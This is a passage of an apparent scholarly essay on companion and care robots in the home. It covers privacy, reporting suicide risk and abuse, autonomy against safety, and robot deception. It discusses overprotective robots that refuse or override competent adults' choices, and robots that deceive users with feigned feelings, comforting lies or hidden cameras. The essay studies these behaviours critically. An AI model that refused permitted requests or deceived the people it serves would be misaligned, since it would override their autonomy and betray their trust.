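To protect privacy, the recorder could store only the robot's speed, the force in its joints and its estimated distance from the nearest person, without any images. These data would be enough to investigate a seized motor or a late braking command, but not a case where the robot mistook a sleeping toddler for a cushion, because the log would list only a cushion. Investigators would need the original image to find the mistake. Mistakes of this kind are likely to matter more as AI models make more of the robot's decisions.

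A better compromise is to overwrite the video after a short time, such as 30 seconds, unless the robot detects a collision, a fall or an emergency stop. But a robot that doesn't detect that it has hurt someone won't save the evidence. If it nudges an old man who falls a minute later in the next room, the video will be gone before anybody finds him. The secure local record of several hours that Winfield and colleagues recommended for RoboTed would cover that case, but a four-hour record would hold 480 times as much video of people's private lives as a 30-second one.

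A designer could have the robot keep technical data for several hours and images for 30 seconds, and give people in the home a button that saves everything when they suspect an injury. Encryption would keep the recording unreadable until someone unlocks it. The manufacturer should not hold the only key, since it could then refuse to open a recording that proves its robot was at fault. The owner should not hold the only key either if the injured person is a guest or a cleaner.

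## Personal data, confidences and the duty to report

An accident recorder needs to keep only the last few hours, but a companion robot may have to store facts about its owner for years. This suggests an argument that privacy and value alignment must conflict, because the better the robot serves her, the less privacy she has. To serve her interests, it has to learn what they are, and that takes intimate data, such as whom she avoids and what keeps her awake.

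The first premise is mostly right. A robot can avoid pointing knives at people without learning anything personal, but it couldn't infer from a general rule that Ruth wants her walking stick out of sight.

The second premise is weaker, because it assumes that the robot learns by watching. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) describes this method, in which a robot gathers data on someone's behaviour over many interactions and refines its model of her preferences and routines. But the robot could also ask her. If she says that she prefers tea, she gives up one fact of her choosing, whereas a robot that worked this out from a month of breakfasts would also have recorded who sat at the table. Asking works less well when people can't or won't answer accurately. For example, a man who is becoming forgetful may sincerely say that his memory is fine.

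Other safeguards reduce the data's exposure. If the robot processes everything on its own computer, the manufacturer's staff and contractors never see the data, although a relative might still get it by questioning the robot. The robot can also delete recordings soon after making them and keep only the preferences it needs to remember, such as "prefers tea". If the owner can read and edit these notes, she can correct mistakes and remove anything she wants to keep private. The notes would also give a snooping visitor a convenient summary, so they need access controls.

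With these safeguards, a robot can learn many ordinary preferences with little loss of privacy. The argument is much stronger for needs that people don't mention, such as help with depression.

### Ramen instead of pizza

In *Not Forgotten*, Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026) tested how people react when a robot remembers their preferences. Participants gave their name, comfort food, hobby, morning drink, dream destination and least favourite kind of music. A week later, 43 of them, mostly students, watched two videos of a humanoid robot head called Kim answering the same six prompts. Kim gave generic answers in one video, such as suggesting pizza, and used the participant's preferences in the other, such as suggesting ramen to someone who had named it as a comfort food.

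| Rating (1–7) | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 3.21 | 4.09 |
| Warm | 3.07 | 3.91 |
| Disturbing (average of creepy, scary, uncanny and weird) | 4.22 | 4.23 |

Aschenbrenner and colleagues conclude that the memory caused no privacy-related discomfort. The study supports this only weakly, because none of the four words in the disturbance score is about privacy. The participants had also supplied the facts themselves, and facts about ramen are unlikely to be sensitive. Even a direct question about privacy could miss some discomfort, because people may dislike data collection but accept it as inevitable, as some of those interviewed for *Is it always watching?* did.

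The benefit was also limited. Twenty-seven of the 43 participants preferred the robot with memory, a majority that could be due to chance. In *M2HRI* (2026), 15 people rated robots with long-term memory as far more aware of their preferences than robots without it, but the improvement in how natural the conversation felt was much smaller. Still, Kim seemed warmer and more trustworthy after learning just six harmless facts, which suggests that personalisation doesn't always need intimate data.

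Kim's software also shows why local storage and fading memories may protect less than they seem to. The robot kept its memories in a local database, but it used OpenAI's online services to encode them. To choose which memories to use, it gave each one a score:

score = 50 × similarity + strength

Similarity, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the memory matches the current conversation. Strength is higher for memories that are recent, often used or emotional. A memory the robot never uses loses all its strength after 20 days, but it isn't deleted, and a close match with a similarity of 0.8 would still score 40. Strong emotion can raise a memory's strength by up to 71%, which favours the memories people are most likely to consider private.

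### What children tell robots

Some of the needs that people hide are urgent. A nine-year-old may tell only her robot that her stepfather hits her, and an older man may tell only a companion doll that he wants to die. Reporting what it heard would break a confidence, but someone may be seriously harmed if the robot keeps the secret.

Experiments on whether children tell robots more than they tell adults have used milder topics, and the results are mixed. In *Robot-Mediated Interviews*, 21 children aged 7 to 9 talked about a special school event with both an adult and a humanoid robot, and behaved very similarly with each. Bethel et al. (2016), in *Using Robots to Interview Children about Bullying*, split 60 children aged 8 to 12 evenly between a robot and a human interviewer and found few significant differences. Children more often told the robot that fellow students were teased about their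 looks, but this difference may be due to chance because the interviews included many questions. Only nine of the 60 said they had been bullied in the past month, too few to show whether victims prefer to tell a robot.

A Cambridge study, *Can Robots Help in the Evaluation of Mental Wellbeing in Children?*, was more favourable. A small humanoid robot called Nao asked 28 children aged 8 to 13 about their mood and anxiety. The children and their parents had already filled in one of the questionnaires online. Children with the most concerns gave the robot more negative answers, and Gardner (2022) reports that some told it things they had not shared before.

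The paper concludes that the children's answers to the robot seemed to identify problems better than either the children's or the parents' online answers. But the researchers had grouped the children by their answers to another questionnaire that the robot had also given, so it is not surprising that answers to the robot separated the groups best. The robot session also came after the online questionnaire, so the children had had time to think about the questions.

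Later results are mixed. *A Longitudinal Study of Child Wellbeing Assessment via Online Interactions* (2024) had 40 children talk to Nao in three video calls, and their answers fitted the structure of the questionnaire better than their parents' reports did. *Robotising Psychometrics* (2024) also found a better fit for the robot's version of an anxiety and depression scale. But a question about crying a lot, from another scale, did not work with the robot, and the paper suggests that children may find this easier to admit on a form.

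Children seem to believe robots are safe to talk to. Mother Jones' *Kids Are Especially Tough to Interview About Abuse. Are Robots the Solution?* (2020) describes an experiment in which more than half the children said they could confide in the robot in a way they couldn't with a human. A forensic interviewer listened from another room and thought up follow-up questions.

Henkel, Baugus and colleagues (2019), in *User expectations of privacy in robot assisted therapy*, analysed 142 interviews about bullying with children aged 8 to 17. Robots conducted just over half of the interviews. Afterwards, the children described the robots as socially more protective than the adult interviewers. Yet two researchers in a control room had chosen what each robot said while watching the child through three cameras. They had told the children beforehand that they would record the session.

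A child who thinks nobody else is listening may tell a robot something she would have kept from the adults who run it. These studies don't show, however, that children would tell a robot about abuse at home, or that they generally tell robots more than they tell people.

### Hyodol, the doll that reports to carers

Hyodol is a companion robot in the form of a soft, talking doll that acts as a grandchild and passes information to carers. The Star's *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026) reports that about 14,500 are in use in South Korea, many supplied by local governments to older people who live alone.

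*Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot doll that twice a day asks its owner about mood, pain, sleep, meals and medication. Software converts the answers to text and classifies them as positive, neutral or negative. The doll also records how often its owner chats with it, does a quiz, pats it or holds its hand.

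Accounts differ on how much of this reaches other people. The Star reports that users agree in advance to share certain recordings with their welfare workers, such as those about sleep, mood, meals and pain. The company says it uses voice recordings only internally, to train the chatbot. But Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025) write in *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* that guardians and welfare centres receive all monitoring data through an app. A woman whose daughter is her guardian needs to know which account is right before she complains to the doll about her daughter.

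Semafor's *ChatGPT-powered dolls are becoming caregivers in South Korea* (2025) reports that the doll also notifies relatives when its sensors detect an emergency. Owners can send an emergency message by holding the doll's hand for more than three seconds, according to Smart City Korea's *Delivered AI companion robot (Hyodol) to households living alone in Jangam-dong, Uijeongbu-si*. The Star describes the doll spontaneously asking people to hold its hand. If one version has both features, an owner who holds its hand when asked could send an emergency message by accident.

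Seoulz's *The Robot That Talked a Grandmother Out of Dying*, which draws on reporting by Rest of World, describes an 81-year-old woman in Seoul who told her Hyodol that she wanted to die. She had not told her doctor, her caregiver or her children. The system alerted her social worker, and within days she had a referral to a psychiatrist. Months later, she said at a community gathering that she no longer wanted to die. The headline overstates the robot's role, which was to pass on her words to people who could help. We also can't tell from one success how many similar remarks the system misses. In their 2026 study, Jung and colleagues still list detecting suicide risk and sending timely alerts as an improvement to be made.

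Evidence that the doll itself improves people's mood is weak. In the 2025 study, 278 people with an average age of about 81 used it for around six months. Their average depression score fell from 6.69 to 5.05 out of 15, and the number at high risk fell from 92 to 51. But the study had no control group, and the participants also received home care. The 14 participants whom clinicians had diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms showed no significant change. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes another Hyodol study in which reductions in loneliness and depression were not statistically significant.

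For the 2026 study, Jung and colleagues trained software on data from 170 Hyodol users to detect depression, and tested it on 45 others. It flagged nine of the ten people who needed a referral, but also 28 of the 35 who didn't. Of the people it flagged, 24% needed a referral, barely more than the 22% it would have been if the software had flagged everyone.

The software relied mainly on how often people chatted, did quizzes, ate meals and touched the doll, and on how positive their answers to the daily questions were. It did not use what they said in their conversations. Jung and colleagues suggest adding the content of speech and vocal features such as pitch and pauses. This might reduce false alarms, but it would mean analysing private conversations more closely. The premise that serving someone takes intimate data is much more plausible here than it was for ramen.

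### 90 true alarms and 495 false ones

Suicide risk, like falls, is rare enough that even a much more accurate detector would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose 10,000 people have a companion robot and 1% of them are at risk of suicide. Suppose also that the detector catches 90% of those at risk (its sensitivity) and ignores 95% of the others (its specificity).

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
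|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct, and the other 495 are false. Raising specificity to 99% would reduce the false alarms to 99, but catching all 100 people at risk would not reduce them. With the Hyodol software's 20% specificity, there would be 7,920 false alarms.

A false alarm may lead a welfare worker to phone a contented widow and ask whether she wants to die, or investigators to question a child's parents because the child repeated a line from a cartoon. A person should therefore first check any alarm discreetly. Jung and colleagues propose a short phone call, a question to a caregiver or a brief questionnaire, with a clinical evaluation only if there is still cause for concern.

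Suppose this check correctly identifies 90% of the people at risk and 90% of the others. It would reduce the false alarms from 495 to about 50, but it would dismiss nine of the 90 at-risk people the detector had flagged. The detector had already missed ten, so 19 of the 100 people at risk would get no help.

Calling the family to check a report of child abuse would be dangerous, since the abuser might answer. The alert should go to someone trained in child protection and should not appear in the parents' app.

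### Reporting and confidentiality

The case for reporting is strongest when the harm is severe and the person can't prevent it alone. A nine-year-old can't move out, and she may not realise that what her stepfather does is wrong. In many countries, teachers and doctors must report suspected abuse. A company that sells a robot as a child's confidant would find it hard to justify ignoring something a teacher would have to report. An adult can ask for help himself, but despair may stop him, and he may have only the doll to talk to.

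The case for confidentiality begins with why people confide in robots. Lee, Baek and Park (2026), in *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups*, followed 12 frequent users of the Hyodol doll for eight months. The users talked to the doll about loneliness and frustration without fear of being judged. They wanted it to remember more, but also wanted to control how often and how emotionally it spoke to them. With the users' consent, the researchers stored 13,403 pieces of dialogue, and one researcher listened to the recordings to correct the transcripts.

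If a robot reports every gloomy remark, its owner may stop making them. He then loses the relief of talking, and his carers lose the warning. A report can also do harm directly, for example if it goes to the relative he was complaining about. Under contextual integrity, one social worker's need for information given to a confidant does not by itself justify sharing it with an employer, an insurer or the whole family.

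People may accept limited sharing. Henkel and colleagues asked 16 undergraduates about a therapeutic robot dog, and 14 would let it record therapy sessions or collect activity data under certain conditions. Some wanted the users' consent, and others wanted to restrict recording to the sessions or to data useful for therapy. A reporting rule could be similarly narrow. The robot could report suspected child abuse and immediate danger to life, ask an adult's permission before sharing other worries, and keep ordinary sadness private.

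Telling users beforehand what the robot will report is fair, because they can then decide what to reveal and to whom. But the warning may silence those most in need of help. A child may fear that the authorities will split up her family, and a suicidal man may fear being taken to hospital against his will. If the warning led 30 of the 100 people at risk to hide their thoughts completely, the detector would find 63 of them instead of 90. The number of false alarms would hardly change, because people who are not at risk have less reason to hide anything.

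The figure of 30 is only an assumption. The children in Henkel and colleagues' study talked even though they knew about the recording, but a research recording is less threatening than a report to the authorities.

If robots reported secretly, people would keep talking openly to them only until somebody noticed. After one unexpected visit from a social worker, everyone in an apartment block might stop confiding in their dolls. An open policy can reduce people's fear of being reported by specifying what happens next. A man may be less afraid if he learns that the first step is a call from a welfare worker he already knows. When a child begins to describe abuse, the robot could remind her that it may have to tell an adult whose job is to protect children, and ask whom she trusts. Some children will then stop talking, but the robot can still give them a helpline number so that they can ask for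 help later without it.

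## Physical safety against the person's own wishes

A robot that reports a man's suicidal remarks overrides his wish for secrecy because his life may be at risk. Most risks adults take at home are much smaller. For example, a frail man might tell his robot to let him climb the stairs alone, or a woman might refuse a pill her doctor prescribed. If the robot overrules them for their own good, it is acting paternalistically, even if it prevents an injury.

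Human carers face the same conflict, but only during their working hours. Maitland (2012), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, describes Mrs White, an 83-year-old widow who broke her hip in a fall and later returned to an apartment cluttered with old furniture, newspapers and boxes of books. She is eligible for a care aide for 15 hours a week. For most of the other 153 hours, no one objects if she steps over the newspapers, but a robot that lived with her could object every time.

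### Why autonomy might come first

*Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (Sorell and Draper, 2014) proposes an ethical framework for ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted a mobile robot called Care-O-bot as a home companion. The paper lists six values that such a robot should promote.

| Value | Meaning | How it relates to autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Setting one's own goals and choosing the means | |
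| Independence | Carrying out one's goals without other people's permission, help or resources | A woman may choose to have everything fetched for her and lose the ability to fetch it herself |
| Enablement | Having the means to achieve one's goals | A rehabilitation robot may push a man to repeat exercises he dislikes |
| Safety | Being able readily to avoid pain or harm | A man may prefer the risk of a bruise to using a walking frame |
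| Privacy | Pursuing one's goals unobserved | Usually supports autonomy, because people can find out their limits without an audience |
| Social connectedness | Regular contact with loved ones, and safe access to strangers one chooses to meet | A man may prefer to be alone |

Their argument for putting autonomy first compares older adults with younger ones. We let a forgetful or unsteady forty-year-old take risks with his own body, so forgetfulness and unsteadiness alone don't justify overruling an eighty-year-old. Age would matter only if it made him less able to decide how to live, and physical frailty doesn't do that.

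Sorell and Draper accept that autonomy can give way when someone's life is at stake, but they deny that safety should come first in general. Most threats to safety don't lead to major injury. If a younger person would rather be bruised for a week than stay in a chair, we would normally let them make that choice. A fall that would be minor at 45 may be major at 90, but they want the threshold for major harm to stay high, because a very cautious robot could leave an older person with hardly any choices. They suggest letting users switch off the robot's reminders to use a walking frame.

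They also make an exception: a robot should refuse to drop its user over a balcony, because it can't normally tell whether the user is competent to make that request. But it can't easily tell whether the man at the stairs is competent either, so this reason alone would justify refusing every risky request. The distinction has to depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Wrongly trusting the man on the balcony kills him, whereas wrongly trusting someone who wants to cross the living room without a walking frame will probably lead to a bruise at worst. Stairs lie in between, and the argument for autonomy is much stronger for two steps down to the garden than for a steep flight.

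### What older people and carers said

*Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) reports on 21 focus groups held to find out whether other people agreed, with 123 participants in France, the Netherlands and Britain. Older people, informal carers such as relatives, and paid carers met in separate groups to discuss four written stories about people living with a Care-O-bot.

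In one story, 75-year-old Louis falls about once a week and can usually get up with the robot's help. After one fall he lay on the floor for several hours, developed a bladder infection and spent days in bed while his daughters-in-law took turns looking after him. They have taken away his walking sticks so that he has to use a frame. They also want the robot to alert them whenever he falls, but Louis doesn't want them rushing round every time.

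All three kinds of group looked for a compromise first. If that failed, older people tended to think Louis's wishes should prevail. Relatives relied on persuasion but accepted that they might have to give in. Paid carers were the least willing to give way, and one in Britain called the alerts "the bare minimum" for supporting Louis at home.

The predominant view in every group was that the robot should call for help after a serious fall, whatever the older person wanted. Participants suggested letting Louis choose whom the robot alerts and, within limits, how long it waits. A Dutch care worker proposed an alarm after ten minutes in the same spot. This would give Louis most of what he wants, since he usually gets up by himself, and would keep him from spending several hours on the floor again.

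Draper and Sorell concluded that autonomy generally kept its priority, but that safety might matter more than they had thought. They had written the stories to bring out tensions between their own six values, and they acknowledged that this almost certainly biased the results. They didn't count how many people held each opinion, so we can't tell how large the majorities were.

Some participants thought that an agreement made before the robot arrived should settle later disputes. If Louis accepted fall alerts as a condition of having the robot, he could hardly object when the robot sent one. But one older British participant assumed that nobody had forced the robot on its owner by threatening her with a care home. If someone had, her agreement would be weak evidence of what she wanted.

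### Dementia, changing capacity and the burden on carers

Sorell and Draper's argument applies only to older people who have the capacity to make their own decisions. Many people are between full capacity and dementia. Respess, Blalock and Lobaton report in *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* that mild cognitive impairment affects nearly 22% of Americans over 65. This condition doesn't by itself make someone incapable of deciding whether to climb the stairs, but it makes capacity harder to assume.

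Torras, in *Ethics of Social Robotics*, adds that a person's state of mind is hard to evaluate and changes over time. A man may understand the risk of the stairs at breakfast but at three in the morning be looking for a bedroom in a house he sold years ago, so a single assessment on the day the robot arrives would be wrong at one of those times. The robot could ask him where he is going and call someone if his answer makes no sense. It should not treat refusing help as a sign of confusion, because then only people who agreed with the robot would count as competent. While he is well, he could also decide what the robot should do if he heads for the stairs at night.

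A different objection concerns carers, since Louis's daughters-in-law had to look after him when his choice went wrong. Sorell and Draper consider giving autonomy less weight the more a person depends on others, but they don't do so for the users they have in mind, who have only moderate physical disabilities. They generally put the burden of proof on the carers. In their later paper, they are more sympathetic to carers and suggest that people who depend heavily on others have more reason to help prevent emergencies.

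Informal carers in the focus groups thought that only interests directly related to care were relevant. This is a sensible limit. It lets the daughters-in-law ask for an alert when Louis can't get up, because they will have to nurse him if he lies there all night, but it gives them no right to stop him gambling online merely to protect their inheritance.

### A robot that calculates when to tell the doctor

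Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, programmed a Nao robot with an ethical rule for calculating what to do when a patient refuses medicine. The robot can bring a patient her medicine, remind her to take it and email an overseer, typically a doctor. Their Scientific American article *Robot Be Good* calls it the first robot, to their knowledge, to rely on an ethical principle to determine its actions.

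Anderson and Anderson (2013), in *GENETH*, describe software that learns such a rule from cases judged by ethicists. It works in four steps:

1. An ethicist enters a case and chooses the right action, here either notifying the overseer or not. Each action gets a score for each duty, which is positive if the action satisfies the duty, negative if it violates it, and 0 if the duty isn't involved.
2. For each duty, the software subtracts the score for not notifying from the score for notifying. We can write this difference as Δ.
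3. The software starts with a rule so general that it fits every case, right or wrong. It then raises the minimum values of Δ until the rule gives the ethicist's answer in every case.
4. If two cases have identical scores but opposite answers, the ethicist has to change an answer, add a duty or widen a scale.

The Andersons demonstrated this with four cases.

| Case | Δ harm prevented | Δ benefit | Δ autonomy | Δ interaction | Right action |
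|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing the dose will harm her, and she refuses it | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | Notify |
| The dose would make her more comfortable, and she refuses it | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | Do not notify |
| The dose would remove debilitating symptoms, and she refuses it | 0 | 4 | −2 | 0 | Notify |
| The dose would bring a small benefit, and she doesn't respond at all | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 | Notify |

The second and third cases had the same scores at first, so the ethicist widened the scale for benefit from ±1 to ±2. The fourth case then contradicted the second, which led to a new duty to maximise interaction. According to the final rule, the robot should notify the overseer if any of these conditions holds:

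- Δ harm prevented is at least 1.
- Δ interaction is at least 1.
- Δ benefit is at least 3.
- Δ autonomy, Δ harm prevented and Δ interaction are all at least −1, and Δ benefit is at least −3.

Suppose a woman refuses a tablet that would only make her more comfortable. Notifying scores +1 for benefit and −1 for autonomy, while not notifying scores −1 and +1, so the differences are 2 and −2. The benefit is too small for the third condition and the loss of autonomy is too large for the fourth, so the robot accepts her decision.

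For a more important tablet, whether Nao emails the doctor depends on how late the dose is. The overseer tells Nao when the dose is due, the greatest harm and benefit at stake, and how long it takes for the harm to occur or the benefit to disappear. Suppose a tablet that would remove debilitating symptoms is due at nine in the morning, and its benefit disappears steadily over eight hours. Δ benefit then rises from 0 to 4 by half a point an hour, reaching 3 at three in the afternoon. Nao can remind her before then, but at three the learned rule has it email the doctor. With the comfort tablet, Δ benefit never exceeds 2, so Nao never sends the email.

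### Where the calculation breaks down

Under the learned rule, preventing any harm outweighs autonomy. The scale has only one level of harm, so a bruise counts as much as a death. A robot following this rule would report the man who would rather risk a bruise than use his walking frame, whereas Sorell and Draper would have it leave him alone. The robot's inputs include the greatest possible harm but not its probability, so a very unlikely injury counts as much as a nearly certain one.

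Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, quote another version of the Andersons' rule, which lets human health workers challenge a patient's decision only if it isn't fully autonomous. The version in Scientific American leaves out this condition, even though the Andersons assume that the robot's patient is a competent adult.

Ethicists could correct how the software treats harm by adding the bruise as a fifth case, labelled "do not notify". Its scores would match those of the first case, so the software would report a contradiction. They could then widen the scale for harm to ±2, which would give a Δ of 2 for a bruise and 4 for a serious injury. The software could then learn to notify only when Δ is at least 3. People can inspect and repair this rule much more easily than the judgement of a large language model.

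This solution depends on ethicists agreeing about the bruise. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018), which develops the same approach, argues that we are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how people should treat each other. The focus groups give some reason to doubt this, since older people and paid carers disagreed about how far to give way to Louis. In *Scientific American*, the Andersons say that machines should not decide alone where ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim reply that not choosing is also a choice. In this case, the woman still misses her tablet if the robot waits for the ethicists to agree.

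Hooker and Kim also object to treating autonomy as a score. They imagine a company that gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison because this benefits ten thousand shareholders. A scoring system could rule this out only if the penalty for violating her autonomy grew with the number of shareholders, which makes no sense. The Andersons' learned rule doesn't add up scores, but the objection still applies because a large enough benefit triggers the third condition no matter how much autonomy is lost.

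Hooker and Kim instead propose that we violate people's autonomy when we interfere with their plans, including any conditions on those plans. If you intend to cross the road when no cars are coming, I don't violate your autonomy by pulling you away from a car you haven't noticed. The man may likewise intend to climb the stairs if they are clear, so a robot can respect his plan while stopping him because of a toy he hasn't seen, but not because he is 85. This is a better guide than a score for autonomy, though the robot has to know the man's conditions, and often the only way to learn them is to ask.

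### Comply, warn, refuse or call someone

Under the medication rule, the robot chooses only whether to notify someone. In *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017) give a robot six possible actions and score them on seven duties. In their example, a warning scores −1 for respecting autonomy and notifying someone scores −2. Refusing a request isn't one of the six actions, but a household robot needs that option too.

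| Response | The man on the stairs | The woman and her tablet | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | Stays out of his way | Puts the tablet back | A preventable injury |
| Warn | Tells him that a step is wet | Explains what missing the dose may do | Constant repetition can become pressure |
| Refuse | Won't carry his heavy suitcase up for him to bring down alone | Won't record the dose as taken | The person may find a more dangerous way |
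| Call someone | Alerts his daughter if he falls and stays down | Emails her doctor | Loss of privacy |

Refusing to help is different from physically stopping someone. If the robot blocks the bottom step, it restrains the man and may make him fall. When a competent adult faces a modest risk, it usually seems best for the robot to warn him clearly once and then comply, calling for help only if he gets hurt.

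A refusal also does more harm to someone who can't manage without the robot. Robohub's *Should a carebot bring an alcoholic a drink?* describes Jack, a severely obese 42-year-old who can't move his right side after a stroke and orders his robot to bring him junk food. If he could walk to the kitchen, he could get the food himself, but because he can't, the robot's refusal may determine what he eats. According to the headline, readers' answers about the alcoholic's drink depended on who owned the robot. Ownership may affect who sets the robot's rules, but it doesn't change Jack's health or his capacity to decide.

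There is little evidence on how people react to a robot's refusals. Draper and Sorell's focus groups discussed a story about Nina, whose robot withholds help until she says please and thank you. One older participant called this "dreadful", and a Dutch care worker objected to using a robot "as a power to change the behaviour of an adult woman". In another story, a nurse wants Marie to walk to the kitchen for her drinks because movement helps her leg ulcers heal. Participants feared that Marie would become dehydrated if the robot refused to fetch water. They accepted persuasion by people but doubted that a robot could persuade well, and some worried that its tireless reminders would wear people down.

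Their reactions depended partly on the role they gave the robot. They expected it to obey if they saw it as a servant, but thought it could reasonably refuse to help Louis gamble if they saw it as something like a nurse.

These participants only read about refusals, and Nina's robot refused because of her manners, not to prevent an injury. People may react better to a robot that refuses to carry a suitcase upstairs because the steps are wet. They may also mistake a refusal for a fault and feel unsafe, as people did with Akalin and colleagues' unresponsive quiz robot. So a robot that refuses should give its reason and offer an alternative. Researchers testing such refusals should record what people do next, because refusing to fetch a box from a high shelf doesn't make a person safer if they then climb on a chair to get it.

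### What robots with language models do

Current tests of language models reveal little about how the models treat risks that people choose for themselves. In Google DeepMind's first ASIMOV tests, for example, models judged whether an instruction was undesirable. But a competent adult is entitled to do undesirable things, and a robot that treats everything undesirable as forbidden will be too protective.

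Models can also follow instructions they should refuse. All four chatbots that Azeem and colleagues tested agreed to put people's mobility aids in a corner, which is close to what Louis's family did with his sticks. A model can score high on following safety instructions and still make either mistake, because the instructions may be overprotective or come from a relative.

A robot that uses a language model has one advantage over a robot that follows the Andersons' rule, because it can ask the man why he wants to climb the stairs and when he would want help. To test whether it uses the answers well, researchers could write eight versions of one request, varying whether the risk falls on the speaker or someone else, whether the likely harm is a bruise or a serious injury, and whether the speaker is clear-headed or confused. The robot should comply when a clear-headed man risks only a bruise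 to himself, so a robot that refused all eight requests would fail the test, even though it would look cautious.

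## Comfort against honesty

A robot can sometimes ease a person's distress by giving a false impression. Psychological safety then conflicts with honesty, which is part of value alignment because most people want the truth from those they rely on. When a man comes home after a week in hospital, for example, his robot may greet him with "I missed you". This may be the warmest thing he hears all day, but we have no good evidence that any current robot misses anyone. Similarly, if a woman with dementia asks when her dead husband will be home, a robot could comfort her by saying he will be back soon.

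### Sparrow's case against robot pets

Sony advertised its robot dog AIBO as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, argued that it is misguided and unethical to give such robots to lonely older people as companions. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The main comfort of a robot pet depends on the owner believing, perhaps unconsciously, that it cares about her.
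2. This belief is false, because the robot only imitates feelings.
3. Affection is good for a person only if its object merits it. Affection for a robot is mere sentimentality, and the false belief behind it violates a duty we have to ourselves to see the world accurately.
4. The comfort therefore does not truly benefit the owner, and a company that intends or foresees her false belief wrongs her.

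The argument depends heavily on the third premise. Without it, a false belief could be bad for someone in one way and still leave her better off overall. Sparrow supports the premise with a version of the experience machine thought experiment. In his version, we connect our grandparents to a virtual-reality device, and they enjoy parties, ballroom dances and skiing trips while lying in a drab nursing home with hardly any visitors. They are delighted, but few of us would find this an acceptable way to treat them. He adds that if contentment were all that mattered, it would be simpler to give them drugs.

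This example shows that pleasant feelings are not all that matters, but they may still matter. The device also takes up the grandparents' whole lives, whereas a robot seal may take up fifteen minutes of the day. The example disturbs us partly because nobody visits the grandparents, which would be just as bad if the device involved no deception. Sparrow calls the duty to see the world accurately a weak one. He also accepts that a robot may brighten an old person's day, as a television or a spinning top might, but he objects when the person treats it as a real pet.

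The Australian trial of the robotic seal Paro lets us test the first premise. The working robot did better than a switched-off one only on engagement, so much of the comfort did not depend on the seal seeming to respond. But all the residents had dementia, and Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) point out in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that some people with dementia believe an ordinary doll is a real baby. Some residents may have believed that even the switched-off seal was alive.

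A clearer test would compare two greetings among people without dementia. One robot would say "I missed you", and the other would say "You were away for six days. How is your hip?" If the second greeting comforts people just as much, designers don't need the false one.

The dispute has continued beyond the first AIBO. UnHerd's *Robo dogs are man's best fiend* (2026) calls the robot dog an "imposter" and reports that Tombot, which makes a robot dog called Jennie, is seeking approval from the American medical regulator.

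### Pretending knowingly

People cry at films without believing that anyone has died, and the owner of a robot dog may enjoy pretending in the same way. Sharkey and Sharkey describe a comparison between such robots and a magic show, in which the magician and the audience create the illusion together. They think the comparison fits people who know something about robots, but not small children or older people with cognitive impairments.

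If someone says she loves her robot as she would love a real dog, although she knows it is a machine, Sparrow concludes that she must subconsciously hold a mistaken belief. This conclusion is hard to test, because he can dismiss anything she says about her own beliefs.

*The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* makes a more modest claim of "partial deception", in which people know that they are dealing with a machine but still empathise with it, care for it or hesitate to hurt it. They don't always do so willingly, because they often don't notice the machine's effect on them.

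Empathy alone is weak evidence that someone has a false belief about a robot, though, since readers also feel empathy for characters in novels. What the person gives up for the robot is better evidence. A woman who says good night to her robot dog loses nothing by pretending. But if she turns down a weekend with her grandchildren because the dog would be lonely, she is acting on a false belief and losing something valuable.

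In a later talk, *Virtues and vices in our relationships with robots*, Sparrow argued that acting out good behaviour with robots is at best morally neutral. Even if he is right, saying good night to a robot dog can be harmless without being virtuous.

### Lying, feigning and hiding

In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher distinguishes three types of robot deception. In external state deception, the robot gives a false impression of the world, for example by saying that a dead man will be home soon. In superficial state deception, it signals a feeling or ability it lacks, as when it says "I missed you." In hidden state deception, it conceals an ability it has, as when it turns its eyes away from someone while a hidden camera keeps recording.

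Danaher argues that a robot's feigned feelings usually aren't deception. We cannot observe other people's feelings directly, so we judge them by behaviour, and he applies the same standard to robots. If a robot consistently behaved as though it cared about someone, that person would be justified in treating its care as genuine.

Engineers built the robot to appear caring, so its caring behaviour is weaker evidence of feeling than a dog's whimper. Danaher also requires the behaviour to be consistent and complete, and current robots fall far short of that. A robot that says "I missed you" but never looked for its owner or asked after her while she was away has shown very little of what missing someone involves. Danaher would probably call its affection unsophisticated rather than false, but an owner who takes the greeting literally is still mistaken.

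Danaher considers hidden abilities the most serious type of deception and calls their use a betrayal. A companion robot shares its owner's daily life and encourages her to trust it, so a company that spies through it wrongs her more than one that spies through an ordinary webcam. Danaher thinks this extra harm is hard to explain if all relationships with robots are fake. But a con man who poses as a friend betrays his victim even though the friendship was never real. We can therefore condemn such spying without deciding whether a robot can be a friend.

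*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024) reports an online survey of how ordinary people judge the three types of deception. Each of the 498 adults surveyed read one of three short stories and rated the robot's behaviour.

| Type | Story | Approval (−100 to 100) | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the world | A robot tells Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's, that her dead husband will be home soon | 22.7 | 62.4 | 93 of 169 |
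| Feigning a state | A robot helping to carry a couch in a shop complains that it will be sore tomorrow | −39.3 | 60.4 | 92 of 166 |
| Hiding an ability | A cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly films a guest | −74.6 | 78.3 | 117 of 161 |

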